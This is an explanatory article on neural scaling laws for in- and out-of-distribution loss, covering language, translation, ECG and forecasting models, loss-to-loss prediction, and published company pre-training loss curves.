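# How out-of-distribution loss scales with model size and pre-training data, and when self-supervised pre-training transfers better than supervised

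## Losses, distributions and kinds of pre-training

A neural scaling law is a curve that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it, mainly the number of adjustable parameters and the amount of data. Developers fit the curve to small networks and use it to predict the error of a large one. They usually measure error on new data from the same source as the training data. But people often want to use the network on data from elsewhere, such as heart recordings from another hospital, or for a new task, such as predicting a diagnosis that nobody marked in the original records. The curve doesn't show whether error also falls in these cases, or how fast. That depends partly on what the network had to predict during training.

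*Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages in developing a deep network. Developers first pre-train the network on a large dataset, then adapt it to a "downstream" task, often one with few labelled examples. Transfer is whatever the first stage contributes to the second.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution loss

Training reduces a number called the loss, which for classifiers and language models is usually cross-entropy. The network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right one. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so it is one bit if the right answer had probability 1/2 and three bits if it had probability 1/8. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, calls the average of this loss over many examples "average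 surprisal". Many papers use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. Others report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of three bits per word is a perplexity of 2³ = 8, the same uncertainty as a fair choice among eight words.

In-distribution (ID) loss is the average loss on held-out data from the same source as the pre-training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) loss is the average loss on data from a different source, or on a task absent from pre-training. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) pre-trained more than 120 networks on a collection of 2.3 million electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They held out a tenth of the collection to measure ID loss and used eleven other datasets to measure OOD loss.

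The definition of OOD loss covers changes of both domain and task. Jiang and colleagues define a domain as a distribution of inputs and a task as a rule that leads from inputs to answers. Either can change without the other. For example, ImageNet-D keeps the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but shows the objects in other styles, so only the inputs change. The task changed for the heart networks that learned from labels. Researchers trained them on only six labels, for rhythm and conduction disorders, then tested them on structural heart disease and the patient's sex. The test recordings also came from other datasets, so the domain and the task changed together, as is common in practice. The distinction matters for measurement because a network can be tested on new inputs without further training, while a new task usually requires training at least a new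 output layer.

The line between ID and OOD is also blurry. A language model trained on web pages, books and code has seen text similar to most test texts. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) lists its yes-or-no division of datasets as a limitation and suggests measuring how far apart two datasets are instead.

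### The joint scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with one formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + A \cdot N^{-\alpha} + B \cdot D^{-\beta}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pre-training examples (for text, tokens, which are words or pieces of words). E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as parameters and data grow without limit. Even a perfect predictor would have this loss, because in text, for example, the preceding words don't fully determine the next one. The second term is the extra loss of the best possible network with N parameters, compared with that perfect predictor. The third is the further loss from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. A and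 B set the size of these two terms, and the parameter exponent α and the data exponent β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

The exponents describe only excess loss, which is the loss minus its floor. If data is plentiful, multiplying the parameters by k multiplies the excess loss by k^(-α). Li and colleagues give the example of ten times the parameters. An exponent of 0.3 then halves the excess loss, since 10^(-0.3) is about 0.50, and an exponent of 0.1 leaves 79% of it. Halving the excess loss takes a tenfold increase in parameters at an exponent of 0.3 and roughly a thousandfold increase at 0.1.

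The condition "if data is plentiful" matters a great deal. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, with α near 0.34 and β near 0.28. For their model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.92: 1.69 from the floor E, 0.09 from the parameter term and 0.14 from the data term. Ten times the parameters would cut the parameter term by more than half but leave the data term unchanged, so about 80% of the loss above E would remain. A curve that varies only N at a fixed D therefore levels off above the true floor, at E plus the data term.

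Researchers estimate these five constants together from a few dozen or a few hundred runs, and the floor is especially hard to determine. If a tenfold larger network takes the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the exponent is 0.30 with a floor of 1.0, because the excess has halved, but 0.12 with a floor of zero. More runs narrow the choice only somewhat. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 code models. The additive law gave a floor of 0.22 and a mean error of 1.03%, while a more flexible formula gave a floor of zero and an error of 0.82%. A replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), refitted the 2022 law to 240 of the original data points and obtained a β of 0.37 instead of 0.28, with α almost unchanged.

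Extrapolation makes the ambiguity worse. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of real training runs and searched for every version of the additive law that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. At 300 times the largest training compute, these versions' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) report a similar weakness in the original 2022 data. The law described the whole set well, but its predictions worsened when they fitted it on low-compute runs and tested it on runs that used up to 50 times more compute.

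The additive form is part of the trouble, because it implies that an extra parameter lowers the loss by the same amount however much data there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that model size and data interact, so that raising both lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. They raised the sum of the model-size and data terms to a fitted power. This cut the error on the most distant predictions from 5.17% to 0.70% on their own grid of runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on a second grid. The additive law is still the usual standard for comparison, and Li and colleagues fitted it to heart recordings. Its exponents are most useful for showing large differences between methods, since a difference of a few hundredths may be an artefact of the fit.

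### What the network has to predict

In supervised pre-training, the network learns to predict labels that people assigned to the data or that came from existing records. The standard example is ImageNet, where training on a photograph labeled "goldfinch" raises the probability the network gives that category relative to the others. Developers then usually discard the final layer, which handles only those categories, and use the remaining layers to compute features, the network's internal numerical representation of an input.

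Self-supervised pre-training makes its targets from the data itself, in one of several ways:

- **Next-token prediction.** A language model reads "The boat drifted toward the" and has to give high probability to the word that actually followed, perhaps "shore".
- **Masked prediction.** Li and colleagues cut an ECG into single heartbeats, replaced some of them with a blank marker, and trained the network to work out from the remaining beats which entry in a fixed catalogue of beat shapes belonged in each gap. The image version hides most of the patches of a picture and has the network reconstruct them.
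- **Contrastive learning.** The same researchers also cut each recording into two adjacent segments. The network had to give similar features to two segments from one patient and dissimilar features to segments from other patients in the batch. Some image methods drop the dissimilar examples and train only on matching views.

Image-text pre-training falls between supervised and self-supervised pre-training. OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, to match each image in a batch with its own caption and none of the others, such as a photograph of a dog on a beach with "our dog at the seaside". The supervision comes from humans, because people wrote the captions, but it doesn't require a predefined list of categories.

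The losses from these objectives are not directly comparable. A contrastive loss of 0.5 and a label-prediction loss of 0.5 measure success at different tasks, so a lower ID loss does not show that one kind of pre-training is better than another. Comparing kinds of pre-training requires a common test on other data.

### Four ways to score transfer

The most direct test is to measure loss on the new data with no further training, which works when the network's output already suits that data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla and Gopher, an older model four times its size, on 19 kinds of text, including medical abstracts, program code and parliamentary proceedings. Chinchilla had the lower loss on all of them, but the margin ranged from 0.018 to 0.108 bits per byte. Jurassic-1 had a higher loss than Chinchilla on most of the texts, but a lower one on mathematics problems and on chat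 logs about the Ubuntu operating system. So even within language modelling, the difference in loss between two models depends on the kind of text.

A linear probe tests how useful a pre-trained network's features are for a new task. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled examples of the new task through it, and trains a single linear classifier on the resulting features. If the classifier does well, the features already make the classes easy to separate linearly. All the OOD losses in the heart study are linear-probe losses.

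A few-shot classifier learns from only a handful of labelled examples per class, usually with frozen features, so it works best when those features already separate the new classes clearly. Marks and colleagues, however, use "few-shot" for retraining the whole network on 1% or 10% of the available labels. Full fine-tuning replaces the last layer and retrains every parameter on all the labels, so the features can change.

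A network can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another. It may encode the needed information nonlinearly, so that a linear probe cannot extract it but fine-tuning can make it usable. Fine-tuning on many labels can also make up for mediocre pre-training, which hides differences that would show up with a probe.

Marks and colleagues tested how well ImageNet results predict results on other datasets, using 26 self-supervised image networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They ranked the networks by each test on ImageNet and again on eleven outside datasets, then compared the orders by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. For outside datasets with new categories, they scored each network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar examples. The correlation with that ranking was 0.95 for the ImageNet linear probe and 0.62 for ImageNet fine-tuning.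 All the tests predicted less well when the style of the images changed.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the networks were tested and from their architecture, and has little to do with what they learned. Networks whose features had very uneven scales did badly under a probe until the researchers normalised the features. For two pre-training methods with both convolutional and transformer versions, the transformer did better at fine-tuning than its probe score would suggest. Earlier work had credited that pattern to the pre-training objective. Comparisons of supervised and self-supervised pre-training across papers therefore need to account for the test and the architecture before crediting the objective.

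### Why loss rather than accuracy

Each of these tests can measure loss or accuracy, and researchers who study scaling generally prefer loss because accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right. Suppose three successively larger networks assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55 to the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The loss falls steadily, from 1.74 bits to 1.15 to 0.86, while accuracy is zero for the first two networks and one for the third. Averaging over many questions smooths these jumps, unless most of the answers change from wrong to right at about the same network size.

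Tasks that need a long answer exaggerate the effect. If a solution takes ten steps and each is right with probability 0.8, the whole solution is right about 11% of the time. At 0.95 per step, it is right 60% of the time. Over the same range, the loss per step falls gradually from 0.32 bits to 0.07.

One defect of loss is that it can get worse while a network's accuracy improves, because a single confident mistake can raise it so much. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.001 adds about ten bits to the total loss, as much as ten coin-flip guesses. A doctor who acts on the top diagnosis may care more about accuracy.

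### From one loss to another

ID loss has recently drawn public attention as a way to judge networks. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use loss as a shared measure of progress, and OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, released a record of its own models' loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed this record for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured all 13 models in the record on one fixed test set drawn from its own code. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such a loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

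An ID loss curve shows how well a network is learning its pre-training task, but people who adopt the network want to know how much that progress improves its performance on other data. A steep fall in loss on one company's code is strong evidence that the network predicts that code better, but weaker evidence that it predicts legal prose or Swahili better. Researchers study how these losses are related by fitting curves that predict one from another. Inferring performance on other data is even less reliable with supervised pre-training. Image researchers have reported saturation, in which downstream performance levels off while pre-training performance still improves.

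## How out-of-distribution loss falls with model size and data

Researchers can test directly whether scaling helps on other data by training a series of models on one source and measuring their loss on several others. This is easiest with models that predict sequences, such as the words of a text or the hourly demand for electricity, because they can assign a probability to a new sequence without further training. In these experiments, OOD loss usually falls smoothly with scale, often at about the same rate as ID loss. How closely the two rates match depends on whether the researchers add parameters or data, and on how they measure error.

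### Language models on other text

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, on WebText2, which contains 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The largest network had 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They measured loss on held-out WebText2 documents and on four outside sources: English Wikipedia, two collections of books, and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

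On every source, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters. The exponent was 0.076 on WebText2 and nearly the same elsewhere, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase cut it by about 16%. The formula has no floor, so 0.076 describes the whole loss. It isn't directly comparable to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted, which describes only the loss above a fitted floor.

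Kaplan and colleagues also describe the result as a "roughly constant offset" between the losses, which differs slightly from equal exponents. Suppose the ID loss is 4.0 and the OOD loss is 4.4, and larger models bring the ID loss down to 3.0. Equal exponents keep the ratio fixed, so the OOD loss falls to 3.3, while a constant offset leaves it at 3.4. Both descriptions roughly fit the results over the range of model sizes tested. The measured gap grew very slowly with model size, so OOD loss fell slightly less than in proportion to ID loss.

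The researchers also compared one large model at different points in its training with models of other sizes that had finished training. Models with the same loss on WebText2 had about the same loss on the other texts, regardless of whether they had finished training or how many layers they had. Within this family of models, ID loss was nearly all one needed to predict OOD loss, though much longer training can weaken the connection. The other texts were also fairly close to the training data, since all of them were books or web pages. The OOD curves cover models of different sizes, all trained on the full collection, so they give no OOD exponent for data.

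### Translation networks and the amount of data

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the data instead in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (neural machine translation). They trained networks to translate English into German on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. They measured the loss of one network design on 14 test sets, which included web pages, news, patents and Wikipedia. Some sets were built from sentences originally written in English and others from sentences originally written in German, which matters because translated text has its own style.

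For each test set they fitted the curve

$$L(D) = a\,(D^{-1} + C)^{p}$$

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, a sets the overall level, p is the data exponent and C reflects the limited capacity of the network. While D is small, 1/D is much larger than C and the loss falls roughly as D^(-p). Once D is well above 1/C, the loss levels off at a·C^p, and only a larger network can lower it much further. In one of their fits a was 1.97, C was 0.057 and p was 0.285. The change between the two regimes then comes at about 18 million pairs. The formula gives a loss of 2.00 at one million pairs, 1.06 at 18 million and 0.88 at 512 million, and unlimited data would bring it down only to 0.87.

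This curve also fitted the outside test sets, most of which had similar exponents, and exponents in the study were generally between 0.25 and 0.3. Small differences between test sets may be noise. When the researchers drew new training samples of the same size, the loss varied by up to 2%, and in a simulation this much variation gave the exponent a standard deviation of 0.02.

If the ID and OOD loss curves have the same exponent p and the same C, the OOD loss is a fixed multiple of the ID loss, given by the ratio of their values of a. Bansal and colleagues did find a nearly linear relation between the two losses, but they call the reason for it an open question. Later researchers have used shifted power laws, which let the two losses level off at different values.

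The agreement may not hold for model size. Ghorbani and colleagues found in 2021 that larger translation models improved very differently on test sets originally written in English and those originally written in German. That difference largely disappeared with more data instead of larger models. An OOD exponent for data therefore doesn't give the exponent for model size, even on the same task and test sets.

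Translation is supervised learning, since each English sentence has a German one as its label, so labels alone don't prevent smooth OOD scaling. But these labels are unusually detailed. To predict a whole German sentence, the network has to use nearly everything in the English one, whereas predicting a label such as "goldfinch" requires much less of the information in a picture. The experiment shows that a supervised network can keep improving when the domain changes, but it didn't test what happens when the task changes too.

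The researchers also tried to change the exponent through the training data. Filtering out bad sentence pairs or adding random errors left it about the same, but back-translation lowered it from about 0.27 to about 0.20. In back-translation, a second network translates German sentences into English, and the main network trains on the machine-made English as its input. When data is the bottleneck, halving the loss then takes about 32 times as much data instead of 13 times. According to the fitted constants, the loss also levelled off higher, at about 1.2 for the best back-translated data compared with 0.5 for ordinary translations. The likely reason is that a translation network makes systematic errors, which don't average out as random ones do, so more data of the same kind repeats them.

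### Forecasting models

Time-series models read past values of a quantity, such as traffic on a road, and predict a probability distribution over its future values. In *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) scaled parameters, data and computing power separately and measured ID and OOD error each time. They pre-trained Transformers with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters on 16.8 billion time points from 39 datasets. They held out 5% of the data for the ID test and used energy and weather records from a standard forecasting benchmark for the main OOD test.

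They scored the forecasts in two ways. One was negative log-likelihood, the equivalent of cross-entropy for a model that predicts numbers. The other was the mean absolute percentage error, which is the size of the average miss as a percentage of the true value. The two scores give different answers about whether ID or OOD performance improves faster:

| What increased | Loss (negative log-likelihood) | Percentage error |
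|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Similar slopes for ID and OOD | OOD falls faster |
| Training compute | Similar slopes for ID and OOD | OOD falls faster |
| Pre-training data | ID falls faster | OOD falls faster |

As in language models, ID and OOD loss follow nearly parallel lines as the number of parameters increases, with OOD loss higher. Extra data, however, reduced ID loss more than OOD loss. When performance is measured by percentage error instead, extra data helps more on OOD data. Yao and colleagues calculate that doubling the data reduces the OOD percentage error to about 90% of its previous value and the ID error to about 97%. Those figures correspond to data exponents of about 0.15 and 0.04.

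They conclude that more data improves OOD forecasts more than ID forecasts, but this rests on percentage error alone, which is known to be inflated when true values are small. A forecast of 3 when the true value is 1 is a 200% error, while a forecast of 102 when the true value is 100 is a 2% error, although both miss by two units. A dataset with many values near zero can therefore dominate the average. The loss curves have no floor, so a loss that is already close to its floor will appear to have a small exponent. The data exponents also rest on few dataset sizes, with the smaller training sets holding 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion time points.

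Even when ID and OOD loss fall at similar rates, their levels can differ greatly. The pre-trained networks always beat exponential smoothing, a classical method that forecasts from a weighted average of past values, on ID data, but on OOD data they beat it only once they had about 3 million parameters. For someone with a new dataset and a small budget, that threshold may matter more than the scaling exponent.

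Averages over many datasets can also hide jumps in performance as models grow. On daily US births, networks with 10,000 and 1 million parameters missed the repeating pattern, while networks with 10 million and 100 million reproduced it. Yao and colleagues show the same jump on two other datasets, but one of them, on Australian electricity demand, also appears in their list of pre-training data, so it is weak evidence about OOD forecasting.

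Their most important result for predicting OOD loss is that a change in network design can improve ID or OOD loss without a matching improvement in the other. They trained two published designs, Moirai and Chronos, on the same data as their plain Transformers. Moirai did better than the plain version on ID data, but its OOD loss fell more slowly as parameters increased, and the plain version eventually overtook it on OOD data. Chronos also did slightly better on ID data and worse on OOD data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that ID loss almost fully determined OOD loss, but they had compared Transformers that differed mainly in size and shape.

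More recently, *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that parameter exponents also depend on how many past values a model receives. Dai, Liu and colleagues tested 21 pre-trained forecasting models on 23 tasks and divided each model's error by that of a simple rule that repeats the last seasonal cycle. In their fitted law, the parameter exponent is 0.0018 times the natural logarithm of the number of past values. The exponent is 0.013 for 1,024 past values, so a tenfold larger model has about 3% less error, and 0.017 for 8,192, so it has about 4% less.

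These gains are small compared with the law's error. Dai and colleagues left out a family of five models, ranging from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and predicted its results from the others. Individual predictions were off by 11.5% on average, but the law predicts an improvement of only about 9% across the whole family with 2,048 past values. Averaging over forecast lengths reduced the error to 1.1%, which made the predictions useful. The law describes the average effect of size fairly well but would be a poor guide to which model will do best on a particular dataset.

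### Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's record from November 2026 provides public evidence on the largest language models. It gives the log-perplexity (the loss in natural logarithms) of OpenAI's base models, which have finished pre-training but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further large gains in capability between 0.70 and 0.68. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token was about 37%. This mean is 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76, and it would be 50% at 0.69. Even small differences in it compound over all the tokens in a file.

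Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines to the rest of the record, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are nearly level in the record, although almost three years separate them, and that the improvement begins with GPT-5.3.

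The cause of the break is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to OpenAI failing to scale up pre-training for two years, then solving the problem and applying two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the two lines exaggerate the change in the underlying pace, because the first is too flat and the second includes some catching up. The steep line also covers less than a year of models.

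There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the record may not correct for this. If two models each have a total surprisal of 900 units on a file, but one model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 1.00, although they predict the file equally well. That difference is larger than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

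Anthropic followed in December, when Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 language study and is now the company's chief science officer, published its curve, which also falls over time. The levels of different companies' curves are hard to compare because the tokenizers and test data differ, so for now each curve is mainly useful for comparing models from the same company.

### Loss as a measure of capability

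Pachocki published OpenAI's record to support a policy. Each company would set limits based partly on loss, and would not train past a limit until it had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. The policy works only if loss on a fixed test set tracks what models can do, including on tasks very different from that test set.

Pre-training loss only partly predicts a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pre-training.

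In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, which have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted a linear formula that uses the base model's loss and the release date to predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year, so loss does not capture all of the improvement. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace would remain without any fall in loss (95% interval 35% to 75%).

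Ivanov infers that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models. It may not carry over, because the date in the formula stands for everything that improved over those 18 months, and developers who could no longer lower their loss would probably put more effort into the other methods. Kaplan raises this objection to a limit based on loss. In Lorica's summary, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

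A company could also raise its model's loss on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

Two indices of capability show no break matching the one in OpenAI's curve. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as longer reasoning before an answer. Loss doesn't capture this difference because it measures how well a model predicts existing text. METR presents the hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its usual reports.

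### Why the company curves give no exponents

The 2020 language study plotted loss against parameters. The companies' curves plot it against time, and successive models may differ in parameters, amount of data, choice of data and training method. A fall of 0.1 could come from a much larger network or from better data at the same size, and these two explanations would lead to very different predictions for the next model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training compute. Training compute combines parameters and data in one number, so that plot could not give separate exponents for them either.

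It is also unclear whether OpenAI's test measures ID or OOD loss. The held-out files come from the company's own code, and the public doesn't know how much similar code each model saw in training. If later models trained on a larger share of code, the test would be more similar to their training data, and loss on it could fall faster than loss on other text, even if the models had the same number of parameters. Ord has raised this concern too.

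Ivanov's measurements provide some evidence against it. He computed each open model's loss on three collections of text (web pages, code and a miscellaneous set), all more recent than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and his estimate hardly depended on which one he used. The correlation was sometimes weaker on individual datasets within the collections. The models also came from other developers, whose training mixtures may have changed differently from OpenAI's. Estimating an OOD exponent for OpenAI's models would require each model's parameter count, number of training tokens, and loss on texts whose distance from the training data outsiders could judge.

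## Predicting loss on one distribution from loss on another

Researchers who lack parameter counts, or who want to compare models that differ in several ways, can plot OOD loss against ID loss, with one point per model. If the points form a smooth curve, researchers can use a forecast of a large model's ID loss to predict its OOD loss.

### Deriving the loss-to-loss law

The shape of the curve follows from the scaling laws for the two losses. Suppose data is plentiful, so that only the number of parameters N limits a model. The two losses of one family of models are then

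$$L_{ID} = E_{ID} + A\,N^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{OOD} = E_T + A'\,N^{-\alpha'}$$

where the primes mark the constants for OOD loss. Solving the first equation for N and substituting the result into the second removes N altogether:

$$L_{OOD} = K\,(L_{ID} - E_{ID})^{\kappa} + E_T, \qquad \kappa = \alpha'/\alpha, \quad K = A'A^{-\kappa}$$

The loss-to-loss law is a power law in which excess out-of-distribution (OOD) loss equals K times excess in-distribution (ID) loss raised to the power κ. The transfer exponent κ is the OOD exponent divided by the ID exponent, so an OOD exponent of 0.3 and an ID exponent of 0.4 give a κ of 0.75. If the exponents are equal, κ is 1 and the relation is a straight line, as Kaplan and colleagues assumed in 2020.

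E_T is the transfer floor, the loss on the second distribution of a model that has learned the first one perfectly. It is usually higher than the floor for a model trained on the second distribution. Suppose that in the pre-training text "account" follows "bank" 90% of the time and "holiday" follows it 10% of the time, while in the new text each follows half the time. When predicting the word after "bank" in the new text, a perfect model of the pre-training text has a loss of 1.74 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect model of the new text. More pre-training can't remove this difference of 0.74 bits, because the model already predicts the pre-training text as well as possible.

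### Six corpora and 528 models

In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested the law on language models. They trained 528 models, 88 on each of six corpora, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The corpora included filtered web pages (FineWeb), mathematical text (ProofPile 2) and program code (StarCoder). To test extrapolation, they also trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each corpus, with about 20 times the compute of the largest runs used in the fits, and left these six models out of the fits.

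They first paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different corpora, and measured each model's loss on its own corpus. The same kind of formula linked the two losses and extrapolated well to the large models. Across all pairs of corpora, κ was close to 1, between 0.88 and 1.13, but a straight line still extrapolated substantially worse.

Developers can use such a curve to fit a scaling law for a new corpus with fewer training runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived one from eight models trained on the new corpus and a full set trained on an old one. It explained about 99% of the variance in loss among all 88 models trained on the new corpus. A law fitted to the eight models alone explained between 45% and 98%, depending on the corpus.

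They then measured each model's loss on the other corpora, which is the case derived above. Most of these curves were again nearly straight. The main exceptions were the curves for models trained on English corpora with little or no code and tested on StarCoder. Early drops in these models' English loss came with large drops in their code loss, but later drops came with smaller and smaller ones.

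The transfer floors were often well above what direct training could reach, even between mixed corpora that look alike. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how everyday situations continue, the fitted floor for loss on the words of the right answer was 2.08 for models trained on FineWeb, 2.39 for those trained on ProofPile 2 and 2.48 for those trained on StarCoder. At these floors, which assume unlimited parameters and training data, a model trained only on StarCoder's code would give the tokens of the right answer about a third less probability, on geometric average, than one trained on FineWeb's web pages.

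The curves bent the opposite way on other question sets. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, κ was 1.08 on HellaSwag but only 0.36 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The ARC-Easy figure is fragile because it depends on a fitted floor of 0.07, which would mean assigning a probability near 1 to every right answer. According to the fit, the ARC-Easy loss falls from 4.75 to 3.72 to 2.91 as the excess ID loss falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. If the true floor were 1.5, the same three losses would imply a κ of 0.55 for the first halving and 0.65 for the second. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that the floors are poorly estimated wherever their fits fail.

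Prediction accuracy also varied by test. Using eight small runs on a new corpus plus earlier runs on FineWeb-Edu, the average error in predicting the large model's HellaSwag loss was 1.2%. For ARC-Easy, the best method had an error of 10.2%. On humanities questions from the exam collection MMLU, predicting one test loss from another gave an error of 23%, while a plain curve of loss against compute gave an error of 4%.

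### Two readings of the transfer exponent

Papers disagree about the meaning of a κ below 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues read it as increasing returns. Li and colleagues, who fitted the same law to heart recordings, read it as diminishing returns. Both readings are correct, but they concern different quantities. Take K = 1 and κ = 0.5, so that the excess OOD loss is the square root of the excess ID loss:

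| Excess ID loss | Excess OOD loss | Excess OOD loss removed by this halving | OOD gain per unit of ID gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.632 | | |
| 0.2 | 0.447 | 29% | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 29% | 1.31 |

Li and colleagues interpret the curve in terms of proportions. Halving the excess ID loss always removes 29% of the excess OOD loss, which is less than half, so OOD performance lags behind. Brandfonbrener and colleagues look at the slope instead. As ID loss falls, the OOD gain per unit reduction in ID loss rises from 0.93 to 1.31. With a κ of 1.5, both conclusions reverse. Each halving removes 65% of the excess OOD loss, while the gain per unit reduction in ID loss falls from 0.82 to 0.58.

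Increasing returns in this sense can coexist with diminishing returns to model size. Each halving of the excess ID loss requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor, which is ten when the parameter exponent is 0.3. In the table, the first tenfold increase in parameters lowers OOD loss by 0.185 and the next by only 0.131.

A high κ is also weaker evidence of good transfer than it seems, because it leaves out the transfer floor. From English to code, κ is above 1, so the models approach their floor quickly, but that floor is high. κ is also the ratio of the OOD exponent to the ID exponent, so it rises when ID loss falls more slowly. If two pre-training methods share an OOD exponent of 0.2 but have ID exponents of 0.2 and 0.1, their κ values are 1 and 2, even though they improve equally fast on new data. This matters when comparing supervised and self-supervised pre-training,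 because their ID losses measure different tasks.

### When ID loss is enough

The derivation above varied only the parameters. Repeating it with plentiful parameters and varying data gives κ = β'/β, the ratio of the data exponents. A single curve can therefore hold for all models only if

$$\frac{\alpha'}{\alpha} = \frac{\beta'}{\beta}$$

If the two ratios differ, models with the same ID loss can have different OOD losses, so ID loss alone isn't enough to tell which model transfers better. Suppose the ratio is 1 for parameters and 0.5 for data, with K = 1 in both cases. If a small model trained on a lot of data and a large model trained on little data both have an excess ID loss of 0.1, the small model's excess OOD loss is 0.10 and the large model's is 0.32.

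Equal ratios are necessary but not sufficient. K must also be the same for parameters and data. The additive law of Hoffmann and colleagues causes a further difficulty, because a sum raised to the power κ is not the sum of the separate powers unless κ is 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore used a different formula:

$$L = E + \left[B\,D^{-1} + (A/N)^{\alpha/\beta}\right]^{\beta}$$

Raising the excess loss to the power κ changes β to κβ. The inner exponent α/β stays the same, so α must change to κα, and the result has the same form as before. The best model size for a given amount of compute is therefore the same for every corpus. This roughly held for the six corpora, where the exponent relating the best size to compute was always between 0.50 and 0.52.

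The test's result depends on which formula is used to fit the exponents. Between FineWeb-Edu and StarCoder, the formula above gives nearly equal ratios of 1.10 for parameters and 1.02 for data. The additive law, fitted to the same runs, gives 1.22 and 0.98. The time-series models of Yao and colleagues appear to fail the test, since ID and OOD loss fell in parallel with more parameters but not with more data, but adding floors to their curves could change the ratios.

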